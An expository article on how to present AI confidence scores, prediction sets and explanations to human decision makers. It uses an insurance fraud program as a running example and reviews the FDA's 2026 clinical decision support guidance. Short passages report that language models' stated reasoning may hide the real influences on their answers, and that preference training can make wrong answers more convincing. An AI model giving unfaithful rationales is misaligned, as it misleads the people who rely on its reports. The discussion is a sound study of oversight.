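They propose an additional requirement, *human alignment*, that the actual rate of fraud never falls as the program's score and the person's own confidence rise. They prove that if this holds exactly, a person can decide as well as possible while following the intuitive rule. A system's distance from this ideal is measured by its largest violation, which in the table is 85% − 45% = 40 percentage points.

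To reduce the violations, engineers can calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of *multicalibration*. The handler would record her view first, and the program would then display 85% for a suspicious claim that originally scored 20%, and 45% for one that originally scored 40%. The handler would have to do extra work on every claim, and the engineers would need enough settled claims to fill each cell of the table.

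*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for everyone, but the researchers controlled which cards participants saw to make participants' own impressions fit the AI's confidence better or worse.

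Participants in the two better-aligned groups corrected a poor first guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Recalibrating the AI's confidence for the worst-aligned group improved the result by only about two points. The researchers expect finer recalibration with more data to help more. For now, the experiment is stronger evidence that misalignment does harm than that engineers can repair it, and results from a card game may not carry over to a claims office.

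The score that best supports today's decision may also be poor for training people to judge without it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised a task while seeing the same highly accurate AI's probabilities in one of three forms, then had to judge without the AI. The forms best calibrated to the AI were not necessarily the best for teaching people to judge probabilities. An insurer that trains new handlers with the fraud program might therefore want a different display for training.

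### Prediction sets

Some questions have more than two possible answers, such as what caused the water damage in a house. A second program that estimates the cause for each claim could display a *prediction set*, a list of all the plausible causes, instead of a single answer with a percentage, such as a burst pipe. The usual way to build the list is *conformal prediction*, which lets the insurer choose how often the list should contain the right answer.

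Suppose the insurer wants lists that include the true cause 90% of the time. Its engineers take 99 settled claims that the model wasn't trained on. For each, they subtract the probability the model gave the true cause from 1, so a high result means the model gave the true cause a low probability. They sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which is, say, 0.85. For a new claim, the program lists every cause whose result would be 0.85 or less, that is, every cause with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a burst pipe 50%, a leaking roof 30%, a flood 12% and a storm 8%, the list contains the pipe and the roof.

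The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new claim comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the results are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true cause is on the list. The lists tend to be longer when the model's confidence is low.

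But the 90% is an average over many claims. It could be 98% for simple claims and 60% for complicated ones. It may not hold in the week after a hailstorm, when the mix of claims has changed. It is also an average over the different sets of settled claims that could have been chosen, so with an unlucky set of 99, the real figure could be several points lower. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases.

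Experiments suggest that short lists help. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some people had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers.

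On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three fixed answers (59% versus 55% for emotions). Much of the advantage came from cases where the set had only one answer. The sets didn't consistently save time. On two of the three tasks, the model's single best guess was more accurate (67% for emotions) than the people who had its help.

Neither group in that experiment saw any probabilities. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared sets with displays that included probabilities. Each of the 600 participants labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no help, and the other three saw either the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. Three quarters of the images were heavily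 distorted, for example by blur or frost, in ways the model hadn't been trained on.

| Distorted images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with sets of about 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, with sets of about 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On easy distorted images, where the probabilities were reliable, the sets were the worst of the three aids. People scored 80% with the sets and 90% with the top answer alone. On hard images, the sets were the best of the three. But where the sets were very long, people did just as well with no help, and considerably worse with the top answer and an unreliable probability. It might have been better to withhold the model's output for those images, which a later section discusses.

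Designers also have to decide whether people may pick an answer that isn't on the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people who had to choose from the set performed better than people who were free to ignore it. But this restriction takes part of the decision away from them. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) point out that it can make someone fail who would have succeeded alone, because the right answer is missing from the list. They found a trade-off between limiting how often this happens and improving average accuracy. A handler who knows that the storm took off the roof should be able to give that answer even if the list contains only a burst pipe and a flood.

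Sets also don't show which of their members is more likely, as Hullman and colleagues note, and a decision based on costs requires that information. On the fraud question, a set containing both "honest" and "fraudulent" would show that the answer is uncertain, but the handler couldn't see whether the chance of fraud was above 5%. For a yes-or-no question with known costs, a calibrated probability is more useful.

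### Confidence from a language model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities provide one way to get a confidence score. If engineers have the model answer the question "Is this claim fraudulent?" with only "yes" or "no", they can use the probability of "yes" as the score. They can then check the score's calibration with a table, as they would for any other program.

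Token probabilities are harder to interpret for longer answers. If each of the 20 tokens in a sentence has a probability of 90%, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. That doesn't mean the sentence is probably false, because the model could have worded the same statement in many other ways, and the probability is split among them.

Alternatively, the model can write its confidence in words or figures, such as "I am 90% sure that this claim is honest". This is easy to read and works for an answer of any length. But the model generates the "90%" in the same way as the rest of the text, which doesn't ensure that nine out of ten such statements are true. Before relying on these statements, the insurer would have to compare a few hundred of them with what investigators found.

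The reader's interpretation is another source of error. If the model writes "this claim is very likely honest", one handler may take that as 80% and another as 97%. With thresholds of 5% and 80%, such differences affect what happens to the customer. A handler may also assume that a fluent, detailed paragraph is certain, even if the token probabilities behind its conclusion were low. Because handlers can be overconfident even when the model is calibrated, the insurer should measure both how often the model's answers are right and how often handlers believe they are right after reading them.

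### Number, category, list or nothing

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in the company's *People + AI Guidebook* for product designers, describes several ways to display confidence. They leave different amounts of the decision to the consumer:

| Display | Example | What the handler can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "20% chance of fraud" | Apply her own thresholds |
| Category | "Medium risk" | Follow the designer's cut-offs |
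| Ranked alternatives | "Burst pipe, leaking roof, flood" | Compare the options, without knowing how far apart they are |
| None | "No police report number" | Judge the claim from the facts |

The guidebook calls numbers risky because showing them assumes that users understand probability. A novice may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. A new claims handler, for example, may think a 20% chance of fraud is too small to bother with, though it is four times both the average and the threshold for an investigation. Printing those comparisons beside the score would help her more than adding a decimal place. A phrase like "20 out of 100 similar claims", close to the form Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used, may also be easier to understand.

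Categories are simpler to read, but somebody has to choose the cut-offs. If "low risk" covers everything up to 15%, handlers can't tell which of those claims are worth investigating. The insurer could set the cut-offs at 5% and 80% to match its own costs. The guidebook also advises designers to make clear what the user should do in each category. This makes the categories easier to use, but a label such as "High risk: refuse" is a recommendation.

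According to the guidebook, ranked alternatives are most useful when the system is unsure, because a choice of several answers prompts people to use their own judgment. The guidebook also lists graphics such as error bars as an option, but warns that some common kinds are best understood by experts in a particular field.

The guidebook advises against showing confidence when the number wouldn't affect what the user does, as with the difference between 85.8% and 87%. For the insurer, 1% and 3% are equally good reasons to pay a claim, so a handler can decide just as well if both appear as "below 5%". The guidebook also advises against showing confidence when it could mislead, for instance because a wrongly high score might lead people to accept a result blindly. The findings in *Beyond Predictions* and the image-labelling experiment support this warning.

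The guidebook recommends testing different displays with users early and showing confidence only if it helps. Some of its advice comes from Google's unpublished user research, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is. Its suggested interview questions are mostly about how much people trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with the explanation. But in the income experiment, confidence scores changed whom people trusted without improving their answers, so the insurer would also need to count how many claims its handlers get right. Predictions scored at 90% are right only 60% of the time, and until its engineers correct those scores, the insurer would do better to show handlers the facts of those claims without the number.

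## Do explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

The remark "no police report number" is a fact about the laptop claim and a partial explanation of its score. It helped the handler because she could check it with a phone call. Other explanations mainly make people more willing to accept an output, whether it is right or wrong. Experiments have found both effects, and which one occurs seems to depend on how easily a person can use the explanation to spot a mistake.

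### Five kinds of explanation

Researchers often classify explanations by the question they answer, such as "why", "why not" or "what if", as Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles, describe. For a handler who has to decide whether to rely on an output, it is more useful to ask what each explanation lets her check. Here are five explanations of the laptop claim's score:

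| Kind | Example | What the handler can check |
|---|---|---|
| Influential inputs | "The policy's age and the missing police report number raised the score most." | Whether those facts are correct and ought to matter |
| Similar past cases | "Two of the ten most similar past claims were fraudulent." | Whether those claims really resemble this one |
| What would have changed the output | "With a police report number, the score would be 8%." | Whether the score depends on something she can find out |
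| Cited sources | "The policy began three weeks ago (policy schedule, page 1)." | Whether the document supports the statement |
| Written rationale | "The customer claimed soon after buying the policy and didn't report the theft, which is common when people stage one." | Whether the argument makes sense |

The rationale is the easiest to read, but it contains a mistake. The form has no police report number, but the customer may still have gone to the police. A handler in a hurry could easily miss the mistake, because the sentence sounds reasonable and nothing in it points her to the form.

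Even if she checks every fact and finds them all correct, the score can be wrong because the program may give those facts too much weight.

### Faithful or only plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the system produced the output, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing to the reader. Suppose the laptop claim's score was high mainly because of the customer's postcode, but the explanation given was "The missing police report number raised the score most." That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. The handler would ring about the number and never learn that the program raises the score of everyone in that postcode.

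Engineers can test an explanation like this one by filling in the number and running the program again. If the score stays near 20%, the explanation was wrong. With a simple model, they can read the influence of each input from the formula. For more complex models, they often use an approximation such as LIME, which removes parts of the input, records how the output changes and fits a simpler model to those changes. The simpler model may match the original poorly in some cases.

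A faithful explanation can also be implausible, which is sometimes the most useful result. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a medical model whose explanations showed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts suspected that the model had learned a misleading pattern.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's explanations give reasons why an answer is correct, which aren't necessarily the reasons why the model produced it. The two are easy to confuse. Such an explanation can still help a claims handler with the claim in front of her. If it refers her to page 1 of the policy, she can look up the date, however the model arrived at its answer. Whether the explanation reflects how the model arrived at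 its answer matters more when someone wants to know how the system will treat other claims.

### When explanations persuade

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But in the studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people were with or without its help. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate.

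Results like this don't show that explanations helped anyone spot errors. Suppose a program labels 100 claims "fraudulent" or "honest" and gets 90 right. A handler who accepts 70% of its answers at random and reverses the rest will, on average, get 66 right (63 she accepts and 3 she reverses). If an explanation makes her accept 90%, still at random, she will get 82 right. Her accuracy rises by 16 points, but she catches only one of the program's ten mistakes instead of three. If the program were right half the time, the same explanation would leave her accuracy at 50%.

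Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. The researchers paid a bonus to anyone who got more than 90% of the reviews right, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

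About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, according to LIME. For logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, because the team found no automated method that could produce reasonable ones.

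On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. When highlights supporting the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant difference. In all three tasks, no form of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence score.

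The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanation improved their accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

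Better explanations didn't solve the problem either. When a researcher chose the highlights for beer reviews, 53% of people found the explanations useful, compared with 38% when the AI chose them, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. For the logic questions, the researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, so people who received a wrong recommendation also received a competent argument for it.

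The participants were online workers doing short tasks with little at stake. An experienced handler might be harder to persuade, but she has less time for each claim than she would like.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance, or following a wrong output, is partly a choice about effort. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier, or when people have more to gain from being right.

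One study tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, and others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. This fits the theory, because a small maze is easy to solve without help, while tracing a path through a large one takes much less effort than finding it.

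The form of the explanation also affected overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information as the highlighted path, but participants had to match each word to a step in the maze. Overreliance was higher with the directions than with the path, and no lower than without an explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In another study, 114 people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

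### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the difference is how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that assessing an argument about a reading question takes roughly as much effort as answering the question. That would explain why Bansal's participants gained little from the written arguments.

But effort can't be the whole explanation, because a highlighted sentence in a beer review is also quick to read. The highlights could look just as good when the AI was wrong. For example, if a reviewer praises a beer's colour and then calls it undrinkable, an AI that wrongly classifies the review as positive can highlight the praise, and a reader who checks will find that the reviewer did write it. In the maze, a path to a wrong exit had to cross a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

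An explanation should therefore help when it looks different for wrong outputs than for right ones and a person can see the difference with less work than judging the case from scratch. This is an interpretation of two sets of experiments, and neither team tested it on the other's task. The maze task is also an unusually favourable case, because the researchers designed its explanations to expose every error.

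For the insurer, this suggests that explanations are better at exposing wrong facts than wrong conclusions. If the program gets the policy's age wrong, the handler can find the error in seconds. But when an honest customer bought the policy three weeks before a real theft, every fact will be correct, and the handler won't be able to tell from the explanation that he is honest.

### Sources, rationales and contradictions from language models

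Language models normally explain their answers without being asked. Kim and colleagues tested how such explanations affect people, and whether links to sources work better. In their study, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this.

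| What came with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

As in Bansal's experiments, explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although most people still followed the wrong answers.

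The best display depends partly on how often the AI is right. Across the experiment, people were right about 53% of the time with sources alone and 52% with both. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have been right 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both. But they would have caught fewer of Theta's errors with both (23%) than with sources alone (32%), so an insurer that cares most about wrongly refused claims might still prefer sources alone.

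Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta's answer was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they clicked on a source and 24% if they didn't. Since they chose whether to click, some of this gap may reflect how careful or doubtful they already were. The links also made people more confident in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) interprets Kim's results as evidence that features that make checking easier work differently from features that make an answer seem more authoritative. A link can help people check an answer if they open it, but otherwise it can just make the answer seem more authoritative.

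Contradictions also helped people spot wrong answers. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time and with the other explained wrong answers 83% of the time. The researchers didn't plant these contradictions, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the effect. The explanations were also short and about familiar subjects, and a contradiction in a ten-page report on a burnt-out factory would be harder to find.

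### A passage from the document or a summary of it

A claims handler often needs to check a detail that a language model has extracted from a long document. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of task with 162 people. A model had answered questions, such as where a study took place and what it found, about three articles on endangered animals. The researchers replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, so that about 30% of the answers shown were wrong. Participants checked the answers using either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, or an explanation written by a language model.

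| Help | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% |

People who saw the explanation detected significantly fewer errors. With 30% of the answers wrong, the averages imply that people caught roughly 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and 41% with the explanation. Those who saw the explanation made up for this by rejecting fewer correct answers, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy might therefore choose the explanation.

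The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while participants expected a second AI's opinion on whether the answer was correct. A model instructed to look for errors might have done better. People who saw the paragraphs, however, were somewhat too ready to reject answers. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, people did best with the full text.

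Other evidence is more favourable to explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which explanations didn't increase overreliance. Participants had evidence alongside the explanations and often used it to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. This is a reason for the insurer to show handlers the relevant policy lines next to the model's rationale rather than behind a link.

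### Better models can make errors harder to see

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure whether a model's justifications help readers judge its answers. They divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader would judge it correctly without the justification. They then calculate the share of each group that readers judge correctly with the justification, and average the four:

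v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4.

Someone who accepts every answer scores 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones. Their average is 50%, the same as random guessing, even if the model is right 99% of the time.

In a small test, 19 students judged answers to competition-level maths problems. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's working. Larger tests used other language models as judges. The models agreed only moderately with the students (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the results of these larger tests may not apply fully to people.

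According to these judges, the most accurate models tended to give some of the least helpful justifications. The difference came mainly from wrong answers. After one small model was trained on which responses people prefer, the judges' success with some of its wrong answers to arithmetic problems fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers suggest that this training made the working for wrong answers more fluent, which removed clues to the errors. An insurer that upgrades to a better model may therefore get fewer errors, but its handlers may miss a larger share of those that remain.

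Information from outside the original justification helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but rewriting the justification in a different style or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence did not. For maths, the outside information came from comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions it came from an external fact-check. The insurer could similarly run its model five times on a claim and show the handler where the results disagree.

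### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but this text may not accurately record how it reached the answer. Zhu and colleagues cite two 2023 papers as evidence of this, one by Turpin and colleagues and one by Lanham and colleagues. Those papers studied models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how often current models leave out their real reasons. Some products also hide the written reasoning and show the user a separate explanation, which may differ from it.

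The insurer's engineers could test its model by running 100 settled claims twice, adding the note "a colleague thinks this is fraud" the second time. If the model's conclusion changed on 30 claims but its rationale mentioned the note on only six, a handler reading the other 24 rationales would see an argument about policy dates and missing receipts, with no sign that the note had changed the result. The test is easy to run, but it can only reveal influences that the engineers think to test.

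### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

The experiments so far mostly involved an AI that gave an answer and then defended it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this arrangement is itself the problem. People fixate on the recommendation, and the explanation gives them little help with any other possibility. He proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the person considers several hypotheses and the system provides evidence for and against each, without choosing one. For the laptop claim, the handler might see this:

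| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A thief took the laptop | A garage repaired the car window the next day | No police report number |
| The customer staged the theft | The policy is three weeks old | The garage bill |
| The theft was real, but the laptop was worth less | No receipt | The model named on the form costs about as much as the claim |

Miller bases the idea on research into how experts decide. Experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence about each. Good experts also look for evidence against the option they favour.

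One way to build such a display is the *weight of evidence*, which compares how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false. For a fact e and a hypothesis h,

weight = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)].

If 30% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones involve a new policy, the ratio is 3. Its logarithm is positive, so a new policy counts as evidence of fraud. If 10% of fraudulent claims and 40% of honest ones come with a garage bill, the ratio is 1/4 and its logarithm is negative, so a bill counts as evidence against fraud. The designer should not display the total of these weights, because it would be a fraud score again.

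Tests of this approach have had mixed results. In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared it with giving a recommendation and explanation. People who saw evidence about the different hypotheses decided more accurately and followed fewer wrong outputs, though they rejected slightly more right ones. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and participants made little use of the evidence. Bansal and colleagues had earlier tested a similar design that highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People became less willing to agree with the doubtful recommendations, but their final answers weren't significantly more accurate. It seems that removing or weakening a recommendation can stop people from following it without getting them to study the evidence.

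Miller intends his approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that are infrequent and that people have time to consider. Most of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims don't fit that description. The 20 that score 90% are better candidates, because eight of them are honest. Spending an extra fifteen minutes on each of the 20 would take five hours a day.

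## What else must a person know to check an output independently?

Even with a perfect explanation of the laptop claim's score, the handler wouldn't know whether anyone had tested the program on thefts from cars. She also might not know whether the program had read the customer's earlier claims, or had failed to reach the database and carried on without them. Either fact could change how much weight she gives the 20%.

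*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the facts a doctor needs to check a program's advice independently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published the final version of this guidance on 29 January. Developers of medical software don't have to follow it and may satisfy the law in other ways, and it doesn't apply to insurers. But much of the list would also suit a claims office.

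### The bargain in the law

In 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from lab instruments and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
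3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of the four is a device, so its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. Under the law, then, either the doctor can examine the basis of each recommendation herself or the FDA oversees the software. While the bill was before Congress, Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* quoted one supporter, Thompson, who said it was common sense that software is only supporting a physician if she can double-check its recommendation. Congress also let the government withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably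 likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

A developer can't qualify for the exemption through disclosure alone. A program that analyses mammograms is a device however well its developer explains it, but one that uses the radiologist's written report may be exempt. The FDA similarly distinguishes a single blood glucose result from the stream of readings that a continuous monitor produces. Software that advises patients or their carers isn't exempt.

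### What developers should supply

The law doesn't define how much a doctor must know before she can "independently review" a recommendation. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* objected early on that nobody could tell what standard the agency would use. The FDA now recommends four groups of information:

- **Purpose.** What the software is for, which professionals should use it, and for which patients. A doctor who treats children needs to know if the software is only for adults.
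- **Inputs.** Which medical information the software requires, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
- **Development and testing.** A plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. From this, a doctor should be able to judge whether the data represent her own patients, and whether there are groups for which the software performs erratically or is untested.
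- **The individual patient.** Relevant facts about this patient, and what is known and unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

Developers can put the first three groups in the software or its labelling because they are the same for every patient, but the fourth has to come with each output.

One of the FDA's examples shows why. A program for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, uses a patient's age and average number of steps per day to suggest follow-up options, such as an office visit or a chest scan. It also tells the doctor about limitations such as days with no step data. Suppose a patient's average has fallen from 4,000 steps to 2,400, which looks like a serious decline. If the tracker recorded nothing on 12 of the last 30 days and the program counted those days as zero, the patient averaged 4,000 steps on the other 18 and may be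 no worse. The doctor couldn't learn about the missing days from the validation results, however good they were.

### The most useful facts first

A complete account of a program's data and testing can run to many pages. The FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, so that doctors can use it without being overloaded. The law firm Covington notes that the 2026 version of the FDA's guidance emphasizes this much more than the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026*, the FDA also now asks for less detail about the method, only enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation.

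The claims office example supports this advice. Suppose a full description of the fraud program takes ten minutes to read. A handler can easily read it once, but reading it before each of her 80 daily claims would take more than 13 hours. Facts about the individual claim must also be short, since even 20 seconds of reading per claim adds up to about 27 minutes a day.

People may also never see information that is placed behind a link. In Kim's experiment with the fictional AI Theta, most participants didn't click on a single source. If a developer prints "trained on two million claims" beside every score and puts "no police report number" behind a link, the handler will mostly read the less useful fact. She could phone to ask about the missing number, but she can't act on the training figure, which is the same for every claim.

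However, the developer has to guess which facts will matter and has some incentive to make unflattering ones hard to find. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether their software lets professionals review its recommendations.

### A mammogram program that fails

The FDA applies the fourth criterion to a program that suggests follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram. The program works from her medical record, including the radiologist's report, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. The program meets the other three criteria, but the FDA still classifies it as a device:

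| What the doctor needs | What she gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, users and patients | Nothing |
| Inputs | The general statement that the program uses the record and the report | Which facts it takes from them |
| Development and testing | The number of cases and sites, and a summary of performance | Whether the developers tested it on separate cases, and the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity |
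| The individual patient | A list of follow-up options | The main factors behind the recommendations |

Suppose the patient has dense breast tissue, and her mother had breast cancer. The doctor expects to order an ultrasound, but the program's first suggestion is another routine mammogram in a year. The doctor can't tell whether the program used the family history. If it didn't, she should ignore the suggestion, but if it did, she might think again. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, and she doesn't know how many of the 100,000 women had it. If the developers tested the program on the same cases it was trained on, the performance figures are probably too good. She can overrule the program, but she has only her own first opinion to go on.

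Another pair of examples shows that meeting the fourth criterion can depend on what a program discloses. Two programs each search a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, and rank the authorised treatments. The cancer program meets the criterion because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises each study's strength, points out which studies best match her patient, and includes the warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression program fails because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or include the warnings.

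A doctor can read a study or a guideline and follow the argument. It is less clear how she would review the basis of a prediction from a model that combines hundreds of facts in ways its developers can't easily describe. The FDA wants a plain-language explanation however complex or proprietary the software is. But its three worked examples that meet this criterion rely on guidelines, clinical studies, and step counts compared with those of similar patients. The mammogram program fails because of what its developers left out, so that example doesn't show whether a complex model could pass if they left out nothing.

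### Why urgent decisions fail the test

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, whatever it discloses, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. In several of the FDA's examples, a small change in timing moves a program from one side of the line to the other:

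| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and a year of a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

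If a recommendation takes five minutes to review and the patient needs treatment in two, even good supporting information won't help, so somebody has to check the software beforehand. The FDA doesn't forbid tools for urgent decisions, and a hospital can still use a sepsis alarm that complies with the device rules.

The FDA's other argument is that urgency increases automation bias, because people have too little time to consider other information. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them to. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, objects that physicians routinely make critical, time-sensitive decisions, and that the FDA cites only one article, which an aerospace institute published in 2004, before smartphones were widespread. One old paper is weak support for a general claim about doctors, and a later section looks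 at newer evidence. The FDA's point about reading time doesn't depend on that paper, but it applies only to decisions that leave no time for reading.

Covington points out that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", so it is unclear where that line falls. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack in the next 24 hours might have ten minutes to read the evidence or most of a day. In 2022 the FDA put the time limit under the third criterion, and critics argued that the law contained no such limit. The 2026 version moved it to the fourth, where it is more obviously connected to the law's wording, but Covington sees no change in the overall approach.

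In a claims office, the insurer mostly determines the time limit. A handler has six minutes for each claim because the insurer employs thirteen handlers, but it could give her twenty minutes for the few she is inclined to refuse.

### When only one option is appropriate

In 2022, the FDA interpreted the third criterion to mean that exempt software had to offer a list of options. Clinically inappropriate options don't help a doctor, but Covington explains that developers seemed to need a list even when only one option was appropriate, which made the interpretation hard to apply.

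Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules (a policy it calls "enforcement discretion") for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will regulate it as a device.

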